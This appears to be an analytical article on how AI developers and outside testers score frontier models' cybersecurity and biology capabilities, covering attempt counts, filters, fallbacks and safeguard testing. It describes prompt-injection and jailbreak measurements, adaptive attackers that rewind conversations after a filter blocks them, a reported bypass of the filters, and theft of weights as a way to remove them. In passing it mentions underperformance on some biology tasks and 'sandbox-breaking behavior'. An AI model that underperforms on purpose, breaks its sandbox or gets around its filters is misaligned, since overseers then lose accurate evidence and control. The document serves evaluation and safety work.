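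The average of 10.75 flags for Mythos 5 comes from a version of the test in which the harness told the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early. Anthropic also ran a version in which the model made a single uninterrupted attempt, and it averaged 10.44 flags. Both versions had a limit of 300 turns. Anthropic's table gives the 10.75 without saying which version it comes from, and the 10.44 appears only in the text. The difference is small here, but a prompt to continue gives the model another chance while letting it keep everything it has learned, so it differs from both a fresh attempt and an uninterrupted one. An attempt count of five doesn't show whether the harness used such prompts.

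OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) contains three tests, each with a different counting rule. For one, a set of professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, OpenAI made 16 attempts at each challenge and reported pass@12. With the standard estimator, a challenge that the model solves once in 16 attempts counts for 75%, and one that it solves twice counts for 95%. The card says the result is "over the best set of rollouts", which could also mean that OpenAI chose the best 12 attempts. In that case, a single success would count for 100%.

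For CVE-Bench, a set of flaws in web applications, OpenAI reported pass@1 from three attempts per task. Its experts considered these flaws fairly easy to find, so OpenAI wanted to test whether the model could find them consistently, at low cost and without making so many attempts that a detection system would notice. Pass@1 suits an attacker who needs to avoid failed attempts, while pass@12 suits one who can retry freely.

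The third test used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that the model has to attack from start to finish. A model passed a scenario if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. GPT-5.4 passed 11 of 15 scenarios, one fewer than GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI calls this a step down. But a model with only a 5% chance of success per attempt would pass a scenario 56% of the time, so if both models had that chance, one would pass and the other fail about half the time. The rule is good at detecting that a capability exists, but a model can pass whether it succeeds rarely or on every attempt.

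By September, OpenAI had dropped the capture-the-flag and CVE-Bench tests because its models had nearly exhausted them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both pass@1 and pass@4 for one of the replacements, SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code. At pass@4, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. When OpenAI compares costs, it counts the tokens from all four attempts, so the cost covers the same attempts as the score.

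OpenAI also ran ExploitBench, but pooled five attempts per flaw where Anthropic had pooled three. Astra scored 100%. Under this rule, a model with a 56% chance per attempt of full code execution on each flaw would score 100% about half the time, so Astra could have failed many individual attempts. Separately, OpenAI suspects that the score is too high because Astra may have learned about the older flaws in training.

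Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI, reports an average and an "at least once" figure side by side. On CyScenarioBench, its set of long attack scenarios, the results were:

| Model | Average success rate | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 5 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 9 of 10 |

From GPT-5.4 to Sol, the average more than doubled, while the number of solved scenarios rose by only one. Much of the improvement probably came from greater reliability on scenarios that GPT-5.4 already solved occasionally, although the set also shrank from 11 scenarios to 10. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* uses the same two measures. The right-hand column matters more for an attacker with unlimited free retries, but the average also matters when retries are limited or cost money, because it determines how many attempts a success takes. Across all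 its tests, Irregular estimated that Astra's cost per successful solution was about a third of Sol's.

OpenAI's most direct evidence that Astra is dangerous has no attempt count. OpenAI's experts had Astra work on a widely used browser. After 29 hours it had a working exploit, which it adapted to the official release in another 12 hours. One success is enough to show that the model can develop such an exploit. OpenAI's threshold for its highest risk level also concerns what a model can do and sets no minimum success rate.

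### Ten attempts at a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also uses cyber ranges, but it reports how many attempts succeeded instead of a pass or fail. Anthropic quotes AISI's findings. On "The Last Ones", a simulated company network, an early version of Mythos 5 completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos Preview. On "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 never succeeded.

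Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty about a model's success rate. The 95% interval is 31% to 83% for 6 successes in 10 attempts, and 11% to 60% for 3 in 10. Two models that both succeed 6 times out of 10 could therefore have quite different underlying success rates. Zero successes in ten attempts don't rule out a substantial danger either. A model with a 26% chance of success per attempt fails ten times in a row about 5% of the time, so ten failures exclude only rates above about 26% with 95% confidence.

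AISI's statement doesn't give the number of attempts Mythos 5 made on Cooling Tower. If it was also ten, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as three successes to none 21% of the time between equally good models. AISI drew no strong conclusion about Mythos 5's ability to attack industrial systems, which fits the evidence.

Once a model has succeeded, uncertainty about its success rate matters less for an attacker who can retry. Even at a success rate of 11% per attempt, the bottom of the interval for Cooling Tower, ten attempts give a 69% chance of at least one success. At 60%, three attempts give a 94% chance.

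When every attempt fails, partial progress still provides information. No model has completed AISI's newest range, "Doing Life", which adds basic defences, and the furthest any model has reached is step 21 of 23. Mythos 5 reached that step more consistently than any other model, but Mythos Preview completed slightly more steps on average. Rankings by best result and by average result can therefore differ even when no attempt succeeds.

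AISI's ranges represent an attacker who can retry without penalty, because they have no active defenders and the software records detections without acting on them. An attacker on a guarded network would have fewer attempts, so the 6 in 10 result is better evidence about poorly defended small companies, which is how AISI interprets it. AISI also expects higher token limits to improve the results, so the figures may underestimate what an attacker with a large budget could do.

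On its shorter tests, AISI reports an average pass rate instead. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the expert-level capture-the-flag tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026). These figures can't be compared with a pass@12 on similar challenges, which counts a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. A model with a 20% chance of solving each task on each attempt would be expected to score 93% on that measure.

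### Attacks on the safeguards

In a test of the safeguards themselves, a success is an attack that worked, so a larger k makes the developer look worse. Many of these tests involve prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file to make an agent that reads it act against its user.

Gray Swan, a security testing company, measured the chance that an attacker finds a working injection within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Anthropic reports that the chance with one attempt was 0.1% for each of three models. With 100 attempts, it was 4.8% for Mythos 5, 6.1% for Mythos Preview and 9.6% for Opus 4.8. Rounding hides the difference with one attempt, because rates of 0.05% and 0.14% would both appear as 0.1%. Measuring over many attempts therefore reveals differences between well-protected models that a single attempt can't.

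For three further tests, Anthropic used attackers that adapt to the model's behaviour. It gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success. The results for Mythos 5 without additional safeguards were:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 (29%) |
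| Web browser | 10 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 (55%) |

The two coding figures together show that the weaknesses are concentrated in a minority of the scenarios. If every scenario had the same 0.45% risk per attempt, 200 attempts at each would have produced at least one success in about 24 of the 40 scenarios, but only 8 had one. The last column can't be used to compare coding with browsing, because the attacker had twenty times as many attempts per scenario in coding.

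The measures can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic turned on additional safeguards in the coding test, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. Anthropic attributes the rise to scenarios that went from no successes in 200 attempts to one, and finds that the difference is well within chance. A single success among hundreds of attempts can change a scenario's result, so the "at least once" figure is noisy where the risk per attempt is lowest.

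OpenAI also uses more than one count. In a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training, it plots the model's success rate against n, the number of attempts the attacker is allowed. The model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the n attempts, which is pass^n from the defender's side. For prompt injection, OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of its internal attacks, counting each attack separately. In Gray Swan's separate test, the estimated chance of at least one successful attack within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different attacks, so the figures don't contradict each other. But even at the internal rate of 0.21% per attempt, an attacker would have a 19% chance of at least one success within 100 attempts, if the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

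The number of attempts is a crude measure of an attacker's effort. Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a public contest to break cybersecurity safeguards similar to Fable 5's. By early June 2026, contestants had made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours of work, and two attempts had succeeded on individual tasks. That is about 500 hours per success, which is Irregular's measure expressed in labour. AISI's specialists, however, found a way to get answers to single harmful questions from Fable 5 within a few hours. They had an easier goal than completing a whole task, and the contestants had no API access for automated attacks. Even so, a large number of attempts by one group is weak evidence of what a more skilled group could do with fewer.

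### Two kinds of test, two ranges of k

A developer that wanted to appear safe would choose a small k for both kinds of test, since extra attempts make the model look more capable of harm in one and less protected in the other. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI does this throughout:

| System card | Tests of dangerous capability | Tests of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | 1 to 5 attempts | 1 to 200 attempts |
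| OpenAI, September 2026 | 1, 4 or 5 attempts where stated | 1 to 15 attempts, plus a curve by attacker budget |

Anthropic therefore allows far more attempts in the tests where a high count makes its safeguards look worse. One likely reason is that an attempt to build an exploit can take hundreds of turns, while many injection attempts are short. Anthropic also points out that one malicious text on a public web page can reach every agent that reads it. An attacker who uses this method has many targets and loses little when an attempt fails.

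Anthropic describes its adaptive injection tests as a "deliberately permissive threat model", because real attackers don't know their target in advance and risk detection with every repetition. It adds no corresponding caveat to CyberGym, which allows a single attempt although real attackers can make more. Somebody looking for flaws in open-source software can work on a private copy, so the software's owner never sees the failed attempts. The AI provider might notice the activity, but not if the attacker runs an open-weight model. The assumptions that justify allowing many attempts therefore fit this work better than an attack on a live network, yet it is for network attacks that Anthropic quotes results from ten attempts.

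OpenAI's choices in March were easier to defend because it based them on what each test was meant to measure. It used pass@12 to test whether a skill exists and pass@1 to test whether the model has it reliably. OpenAI also warns in both system cards that its capability results are lower bounds. That warning is more useful when readers can see how quickly a score rises with k, as they can for SRE-Bench. A developer that has already made five attempts per task could publish the number of successes for each task. Readers could then calculate pass@k for any k up to five and choose the value that fits the attacker they are worried about.

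## Safeguards on and off: which system was measured

A model that builds a working browser exploit in its developer's tests may refuse when a customer asks for one, because the developer switched off some of its safeguards for the tests. The label "safeguards off" is inexact because a released model usually has several layers of protection, and a tester can remove some and leave others in place.

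### Refusals, system prompts, filters and fallbacks

Some refusals are trained into the model's weights, so they remain when every external filter is off. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without deployment filters on harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages, and the model still gave a harmless response to 97.1% of them.

Tests through the API and through the app can give different results even when the model and its filters are identical, because the app adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the provider puts before every conversation. Fable 5 gave harmless responses to 96.9% of the same requests through the API without a system prompt, and to 98.5% with a near-final version of the prompt for claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The prompt cut harmful responses by about half, but it also raised the share of harmless requests that Fable 5 refused from 0.01% to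 0.49%.

Classifiers are separate from the model and check its conversations. Anthropic's cybersecurity filter for Fable 5 has two stages. A probe that reads the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second language model. The system uses both results to determine whether to block the conversation. Fable 5 has further classifiers for biology and chemistry, for the development of frontier AI models, and for distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's outputs. The effect of the filters shows up in the few subjects they target. They made no measurable difference on the broad set of harmful requests, where the scores were 96.9% and 97.1%, each with a margin of error of 0.2 points.

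The handling of a blocked request depends on how the customer reaches the model. Anthropic's apps send the request to the latest Claude Opus model (Opus 4.8 in June 2026) and notify the user of the switch. The Messages API, which developers use to build their own products, returns a refusal with a reason unless the developer has turned on this fallback. Two testers using the same model and filters could therefore get different results, with one recording an Opus answer and the other recording no answer.

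For frontier AI development, Anthropic first used a different kind of safeguard, which altered the model's capabilities while it was running. It had replaced that safeguard with a fallback by June 11, two days after publishing the system card. A tester can count blocks and fallbacks, but can't easily notice that a model is working below its normal ability.

### Helpful-only, underlying and deployed

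These layers make it possible to test one model in at least three versions, and a score from each version supports a different claim.

| Version | Trained refusals | Deployment filters | What its score is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only version | mostly removed | off | what the model could do for someone who got past every safeguard |
| Underlying model | in place | off | what the model could do if the filters failed, on tasks it doesn't refuse |
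| Deployed system | in place | on | what users receive |

Developers make helpful-only versions because a refusal in a test of dangerous knowledge can look like ignorance. Anthropic used one for its expert attacks on the model, for experiments on how much the model helps people plan weapons, and for automated tests on known biological weapons. It used the final Mythos 5 for its automated tests on novel weapons, where refusals weren't lowering the results.

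The helpful-only version came from an earlier stage of training than the final Mythos 5. Anthropic did not compare the two directly but expects them to have broadly similar capabilities in the areas that matter for risk. The helpful-only version showed some tendency to consider refusing, or to underperform, on a small fraction of biology tasks, so its results could be slightly too low. Anthropic thinks this doesn't significantly affect its conclusions.

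The helpful-only score matters most if somebody steals the weights. The classifiers are separate from the weights, so a thief could run the model without them and retrain it to refuse less. Anthropic thinks that a highly sophisticated state group making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by theft. No score for Fable 5 is relevant to that danger.

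Filters can also fail without a theft. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5* reports that the model was temporarily unavailable because Amazon had found a way around its cybersecurity protections. While such a bypass works, Mythos 5's scores are a better guide than Fable 5's to what an attacker can get.

The name Mythos 5 covers configurations with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's launch post, partners who defend critical software receive the model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. A planned programme for biologists will lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. Anthropic ran its own cybersecurity tests of Mythos 5 with all safeguards off, but it ran OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about old US Treasury documents, with the production classifiers on. The classifiers probably rarely triggered on Treasury documents, but a report still needs to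 state which safeguards were on as well as the model's name.

### The Terminal-Bench scores

In Anthropic's Terminal-Bench 2.1 runs at high effort, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, a filter intervened and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the attempt, so the 84.3% includes attempts that Opus 4.8 finished.

The simplest prediction treats Fable 5 as a random mixture of the other two. If f is the share of attempts handed over, M the score of Mythos 5 and O the score of Opus 4.8, the mixture scores

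(1 − f)·M + f·O = 0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9%.

Of the 445 attempts, 93 (20.9%) were handed over. Fable 5 succeeded in about 375 attempts and Mythos 5 in about 392, a difference of 17. If the handed-over attempts had been chosen at random, the difference would have been only five. Fable 5's actual score was 2.6 points lower than random handover would predict.

If the handovers caused all of the loss, each one lowered the chance of success by an average of 17.7 points (3.7 / 0.209). That is more than three times Mythos 5's overall lead over Opus 4.8.

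One possible reason is that the filters target subjects such as cybersecurity, where Mythos 5 is much stronger than Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, the test of exploits against Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5 reached almost twice as many capability flags as Opus 4.8. If the interrupted Terminal-Bench tasks resemble that work, replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 lowers scores more on them than on an average task.

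Long attempts are also more likely to trigger a filter. If each turn independently has a 1.2% chance of triggering one, the chance of at least one interruption is about 21% for a 20-turn attempt and about 45% for a 50-turn attempt. Harder tasks tend to take more turns, so handovers may be more common on them. Raising the effort level usually adds steps, so it could also make handovers more common.

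The handover itself may also reduce performance. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on attempts it started itself. When it replaces Fable 5, it continues from another model's plan and half-finished work, with part of the time limit already used.

Finally, the gap may be noise. The difference between the predicted 86.9% and the measured 84.3% has a standard error of about 2.1 points by the usual formula. If the random mixture were correct, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 23% of the time. The formula probably overstates the noise on a fixed set of tasks, so the true probability may be lower, but it is too high to dismiss. If Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had equal true scores, a gap of at least 3.7 points, the difference measured between them, would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

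The published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Scores for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on just the tasks that triggered the filters would show whether those tasks were unusually hard for Opus 4.8. To measure the effect of the handover, a tester could turn the filters off and switch from Mythos 5 to Opus 4.8 at random points. Reducing the noise would require more attempts.

### The same filters without a fallback

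Fable 5's 84.3% applies only with the fallback turned on. The API leaves it off by default, so a developer who keeps that setting gets a refusal in the interrupted attempts, and a harness that stops at the refusal records a failure.

The published figures imply that Fable 5 would have scored between 63.4% and 79.1% without a fallback, with the 93 interrupted attempts counted as failures. The lower figure assumes that all 93 were among its 375 successes, which leaves 282. The upper figure assumes that all 352 uninterrupted attempts succeeded. The fallback therefore puts Fable 5 just ahead of GPT-5.5, which Anthropic lists at 83.4%, instead of behind it.

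Anthropic has published cybersecurity results for both versions of this condition. The graph in its launch post comes from a mode in which the filters block responses and no other model takes over, and Anthropic reports that the filters prevent Fable 5 from making any progress on the tasks. According to the system card, Fable 5 performs nearly identically to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, but this assumes that another model takes over when a response is blocked. Someone who read only the launch post might conclude that Fable 5 is useless for this work, although an app user would receive help from Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards.

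The distinction also affects tests of the safeguards. Anthropic built an automated attacker that tries to get a model to complete short cybersecurity tasks and can rewind the conversation when a filter blocks it. Anthropic chose tasks that models as capable as Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would suggest that the safeguards worked, not that the model lacked skill. The attacker completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5.

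The mention of blocking and rewinding suggests that the fallback was off when Anthropic tested Fable 5. With the fallback on, an attacker whose request triggered the filter would reach Opus 4.8, where the same method works 57% of the time. The 5% figure therefore measures how often Fable 5 itself helped. It supports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 adds nothing to what attackers could already get from Opus 4.8, but it doesn't show that the whole deployed system stops 95% of such tasks.

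### Benchmarks that the filters barely affect, and those they take over

On most of the benchmarks for which Anthropic gives comparable scores, the filters made little or no difference (all figures are percentages):

| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3 | 80.0 | 69.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5 | 95.0 | 88.6 |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer by mouse and keyboard) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
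| Toolathlon (office and business tasks with many tools) | 61.7 | 61.7 | 59.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |

SWE-bench Pro is the most informative row because Mythos 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 11.1 points there, so frequent handovers would be easy to see. Under the random-mixture formula, a loss of 0.3 points corresponds to handovers in about 3% of attempts, but noise could account for a difference that small, so the true share may be zero. For SWE-bench Verified, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports the same 95% score from the testing firm Vals AI.

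Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had equal average scores on Toolathlon, but Fable 5 was slightly less consistent. In three attempts at each of the 108 tasks, Fable 5 solved 74 tasks at least once and 60 every time, while Mythos 5 solved 72 at least once and 63 every time. A filter that interrupts only some attempts at a task would make results less consistent, but differences of two and three tasks are too small to show that this happened.

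On ExploitBench, by contrast, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 of the 300 turns allowed. (The total of 410 fits five attempts at each of the 41 flaws in both versions of the test.) Opus 4.8 would therefore have finished almost every run. Anthropic gives no cybersecurity scores for Fable 5 and refers readers to those for Opus 4.8.

That is a reasonable estimate, but it isn't a measurement. Fable 5 would have worked on each flaw for 27 turns on average before handing it to Opus 4.8. That work might give Opus 4.8 a useful start or leave it with an approach it can't finish. On Terminal-Bench, the two models together did score lower than a simple calculation predicts.

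Similarly, ProgramBench has no Fable 5 score because the cybersecurity filters block the reconstruction of compiled programs, even for harmless purposes. Biology filters affected LAB-Bench FigQA, a set of questions about figures in biology papers. Anthropic measured a lower score for Fable 5 and attributes it to filters that flagged the images, not to weaker vision. FigQA doesn't appear in the card's summary table.

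Anthropic leaves out Fable 5's scores on the benchmarks where the filters intervene most, so readers who judge the filters' effect by the pairs of scores in the summary table will underestimate it. According to a footnote to the table, the fallback is "why certain benchmarks score slightly lower on Fable", which is accurate for the five pairs above. On ExploitBench, however, Opus 4.8 reached about half as many flags as Mythos 5, so a Fable 5 score close to Opus 4.8's would be much lower than Mythos 5's.

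Some scores look comparable but come from different tests. On OfficeQA Pro, a harder part of the benchmark about Treasury documents, Mythos 5 scored 67.1% and Fable 5 scored 57.9%. The 9-point gap is probably due to the test setup rather than the filters. Anthropic ran the first test with extracted text, while the data company Databricks ran the second with page images. Opus 4.8 scored 66.2% in the first test and 48.1% in the second, so the change of test alone lowered its score by 18 points.

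Benchmarks also poorly predict how often ordinary users trigger the filters. Anthropic's launch post reports that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involve no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5. The share of attempts interrupted on Terminal-Bench was at least four times the share of sessions with a fallback, and almost every ExploitBench run triggered the filters. A company that uses Fable 5 to write financial reports can therefore mostly rely on Mythos 5's scores, while Opus 4.8's scores are more relevant to one that tests networks for weaknesses.

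### Scores without filters on a leaderboard with them

Below its ExploitBench results, Anthropic warns that scores measured with all safeguards off "may not be directly comparable" to public leaderboard entries from models tested as deployed. A leaderboard operator usually has the same access as any other customer, so attempts that a filter blocks count as failures.

If a developer tests its model X with filters off and compares the score with a competitor's leaderboard score for model Y with filters on, X's apparent lead includes the points Y lost to its filters, which can be many on a cybersecurity benchmark. If somebody instead submits X's filtered public version to the leaderboard and compares its score with an unfiltered score for Y, the error favors Y.

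Anthropic says that all safeguards were off for every model in its ExploitBench table, which includes GPT-5.5. But a company can't normally switch off a competitor's filters, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it ran GPT-5.5 without them. If some of OpenAI's filters were still active, the score listed for GPT-5.5 understates what the underlying model can do.

Two models are easier to compare when they are tested under the same condition and the report states it. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on a benchmark of 1,829 known software flaws that the model has to find again. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports scores of 89.6% for Mythos 5.2 and 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with safeguards disabled. The 8.3-point lead is too large to be sampling error, and Opus 5.5's filters can't have caused it. Neither score predicts the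 performance ordinary users will get, because they use Fable 5.2, whose filters pass high-risk cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8.

### Different filters under the same name

Developers can change filters without retraining the model or renaming it. Anthropic describes its results for Fable 5's handling of harmful requests as a "point-in-time snapshot" from early June 2026, because it updates system prompts and classifiers on a different schedule from its models. The main changes since the launch of Fable 5 were:

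| Date in 2026 | Model | Filters and fallback |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 | most biology requests, and flagged cybersecurity requests, go to Opus 4.8 |
| June 11 | Fable 5 | a fallback replaces the safeguard that altered the model's capabilities in AI development |
| August 7 | Fable 5 | about 85% fewer biology blocks, with Opus 5 as the fallback |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology |

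The August change is the clearest reason to put a date next to a score. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology that could also serve a weapons programme. Punto Informatico instead describes an 85% drop in blocks on harmless requests. On that reading, the overall drop would be smaller than 85% if the filters still stop nearly all dangerous requests.

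By a rough calculation, the change in filters alone could have raised Fable 5's biology score by about five points. On the hard part of BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark, Mythos 5 scored 46.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%. If the June filters sent every task to Opus 4.8, Fable 5 would have scored about 40%. If the August filters interrupted 85% fewer of the same tasks, with Opus 4.8 still the fallback, it would have scored about 45%. The real change could be larger or smaller, because the 85% comes from users' requests and benchmark tasks may trigger the filters more often. A reader who saw the two scores could easily mistake the difference for an improvement in the model.

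The fallback model can also change the score. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's apps sent blocked requests to whichever Opus model was most recent. If a fraction f of attempts is handed over and a new fallback scores g points higher than the old one, the deployed system gains roughly f·g points. With 20.9% of attempts handed over and a fallback 5 points better, Fable 5's score would rise by about one point without any change to its weights or filters.

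A new version number covers changes to both the model and its filters. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 had fewer wrongful blocks than Fable 5 did at launch, and that Fable 5.2 has fewer still. Help Net Security reports that in early testing in three Anthropic products, cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, and biology blocks fell by about 40%. If these two subjects made up all the blocks, the overall drop of 55% implies that about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity.

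A filter may block fewer requests because it has become more accurate or because it has become more lenient. To tell which, readers also need to know the share of harmful requests it still catches. Anthropic states that the new safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. If that is correct, the drop in blocks came mostly from harmless requests.

These changes make it hard to read a trend from Fable scores alone. If Fable 5.2 beats Fable 5.1 on a benchmark with many security tasks, part of the gain may come from fewer interruptions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two names still refer to one underlying model. A reader can therefore isolate the change in the model by comparing Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5.2, both with filters off. The corresponding Fable scores show how much of that change reached the public.

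### Restricted and public versions

OpenAI has divided access in a similar way since GPT-6 Astra. A small group gets the model's full cybersecurity capability, while the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. The browser exploit that Astra developed in OpenAI's tests is therefore evidence of what the small group could do with the model. The public version would probably refuse the same task.

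Refusals and fallbacks lead to different scores even when the underlying models are equally good. Suppose two models each solve 88% of a benchmark's tasks, and their filters block the same randomly chosen fifth of the tasks. If the first developer's system refuses those tasks, it scores 70.4%. If the second developer's system passes them to an older model that solves 82.7%, it scores 86.9%. The gap of more than 16 points comes entirely from what each system does after a block. The higher score fairly describes what the second developer's users receive, but part of it comes from the older model, while the lower score comes entirely from the model named in the table.

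The UK AI Security Institute tested models for Anthropic both with and without safeguards. Early checkpoints of Mythos 5 succeeded in six of ten attempts on a simulated company network, and Anthropic states that the safeguards were off for its cybersecurity results. Training had not finished when these checkpoints were saved, so the released model may be somewhat stronger or weaker.

The institute tested the version of the safeguards that Anthropic launched with Fable 5. About two days after first getting the model to answer single harmful questions, its specialists could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long one. The institute calls these interim results from a short testing period and warns against treating the time taken as a measure of the safeguards' strength. The capability test shows what the model could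 do if the filters failed, while the safeguard test gives an early indication of how much work it takes to get past them.

Tests of safeguards can also use a stand-in for the released system. The public contest that drew about 100,000 attempts tested Opus 4.8 with filters similar to Fable 5's. The classifier was the same, but the probe reads a model's internal activity, so Anthropic had to train a separate one for Opus 4.8. Anthropic believes the two systems are similar but acknowledges they are not identical. A private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none successful. Most of the evidence from the contests therefore concerns a system the public never used.

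## How independent testers scored a model that hands requests to another

Anthropic could publish scores for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but most outside testers had access only to Fable 5. When its filters stopped an attempt, the testers had to decide what to record. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how several organisations handled this in June 2026. One tester's score for Fable 5 on a science benchmark was either 93% or 56%, depending on how the tester counted refusals.

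### Three ways to count a refusal

Testers who used the API could either count each refusal as a failure or turn on the fallback to Opus 4.8. For testers who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as their harness, the fallback was automatic. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event but not in the answer, so a tester who didn't search the logs would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

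Let f be the share of attempts that a filter interrupts, a the success rate on the other attempts, and b the success rate on the interrupted attempts after another model takes over. Testers can then calculate three scores:

| Scoring rule | Score | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal counts as a failure | (1 − f)·a | how often a user without a fallback gets a correct result |
| The fallback's answer counts | (1 − f)·a + f·b | how often a user with the fallback gets a correct result |
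| Only untouched attempts count | a | how well the model does on work that the filters leave alone |

Counting refusals as failures never gives the highest of the three scores. Counting the fallback's answers adds f·b, the share of all attempts that succeeded with the fallback's help. None of the rules gives the underlying model's score on the whole benchmark, because nobody knows how it would have finished the interrupted attempts.

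The three scores can differ widely. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives two of them for the September version of the model, along with the number of runs in which a fallback helped. The last column below is calculated from those figures. SRE-Bench is the reverse-engineering test that OpenAI also uses.

| Benchmark | Runs with fallback | Refusal is a failure | Fallback counts | Untouched runs only |
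|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 79.0% | 85.0% | 86.5% |
| SRE-Bench | 195 of 262 | 10.7% | 22.9% | 41.8% |

On SRE-Bench, 60 of 262 runs succeeded (22.9%), and a fallback model helped with 32 of those successes. Fable 5.1 worked without interruption in only 67 runs and succeeded in 28 of them, which is 41.8% of the uninterrupted runs and 10.7% of all runs. A headline could accurately give its score as 11%, 23% or 42%, and readers could not tell from the number alone which scoring rule had produced it.

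### A large drop that the average barely registers

Vals AI ran the original Fable 5 at max effort and turned on the Opus 4.8 fallback because the API often refused requests, especially questions about biology and cybersecurity. With the fallback, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When refusals counted as failures, the score was 55.56%, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th.

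The two scores imply that Opus 4.8, the fallback, answered between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions. The lower figure is the gap between the scores, which is the share of all answers that were correct and came from Opus 4.8. The upper figure adds the 6.8% of final answers that were wrong, since Opus 4.8 could have given all of them. Fable 5 was therefore right on between 89% and 100% of the questions it answered itself. Its fall to 94th place reflects how often the filters blocked science questions and is almost no evidence of how well it knows science.

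Over the same change of rule, the Vals Index, the firm's overall score, fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. An index is a weighted average, so it changes by

Δindex = w₁·Δ₁ + w₂·Δ₂ + … + w_m·Δ_m,

where w is a benchmark's weight and Δ its change in score. Counting refusals as failures can't raise any benchmark's score. If GPQA had been one of ten equally weighted benchmarks, its drop alone would have lowered the index by 3.8 points. The actual drop of 0.22 points means that GPQA's weight was at most 0.6%, so the index almost certainly leaves GPQA out.

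The small change in the index is still useful to customers whose work resembles its tasks, since the filters rarely lower Fable 5's scores on them, but it doesn't show how much the filters would affect a chemist's work. Even if the index had included one badly affected benchmark, a low weight would have obscured much of the drop. In September, for example, Fable 5.1 lost 12.2 points on SRE-Bench when fallback-assisted runs counted as failures, but its index score fell by only about one point, from 67.87% to 66.85%.

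### Counting every fallback answer

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its release, in support of Anthropic. Its results included all the answers from Opus 4.8, the fallback model. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the firm's index, about five points ahead of GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 took over in about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, compared with Anthropic's figure of under 5% for ordinary sessions.

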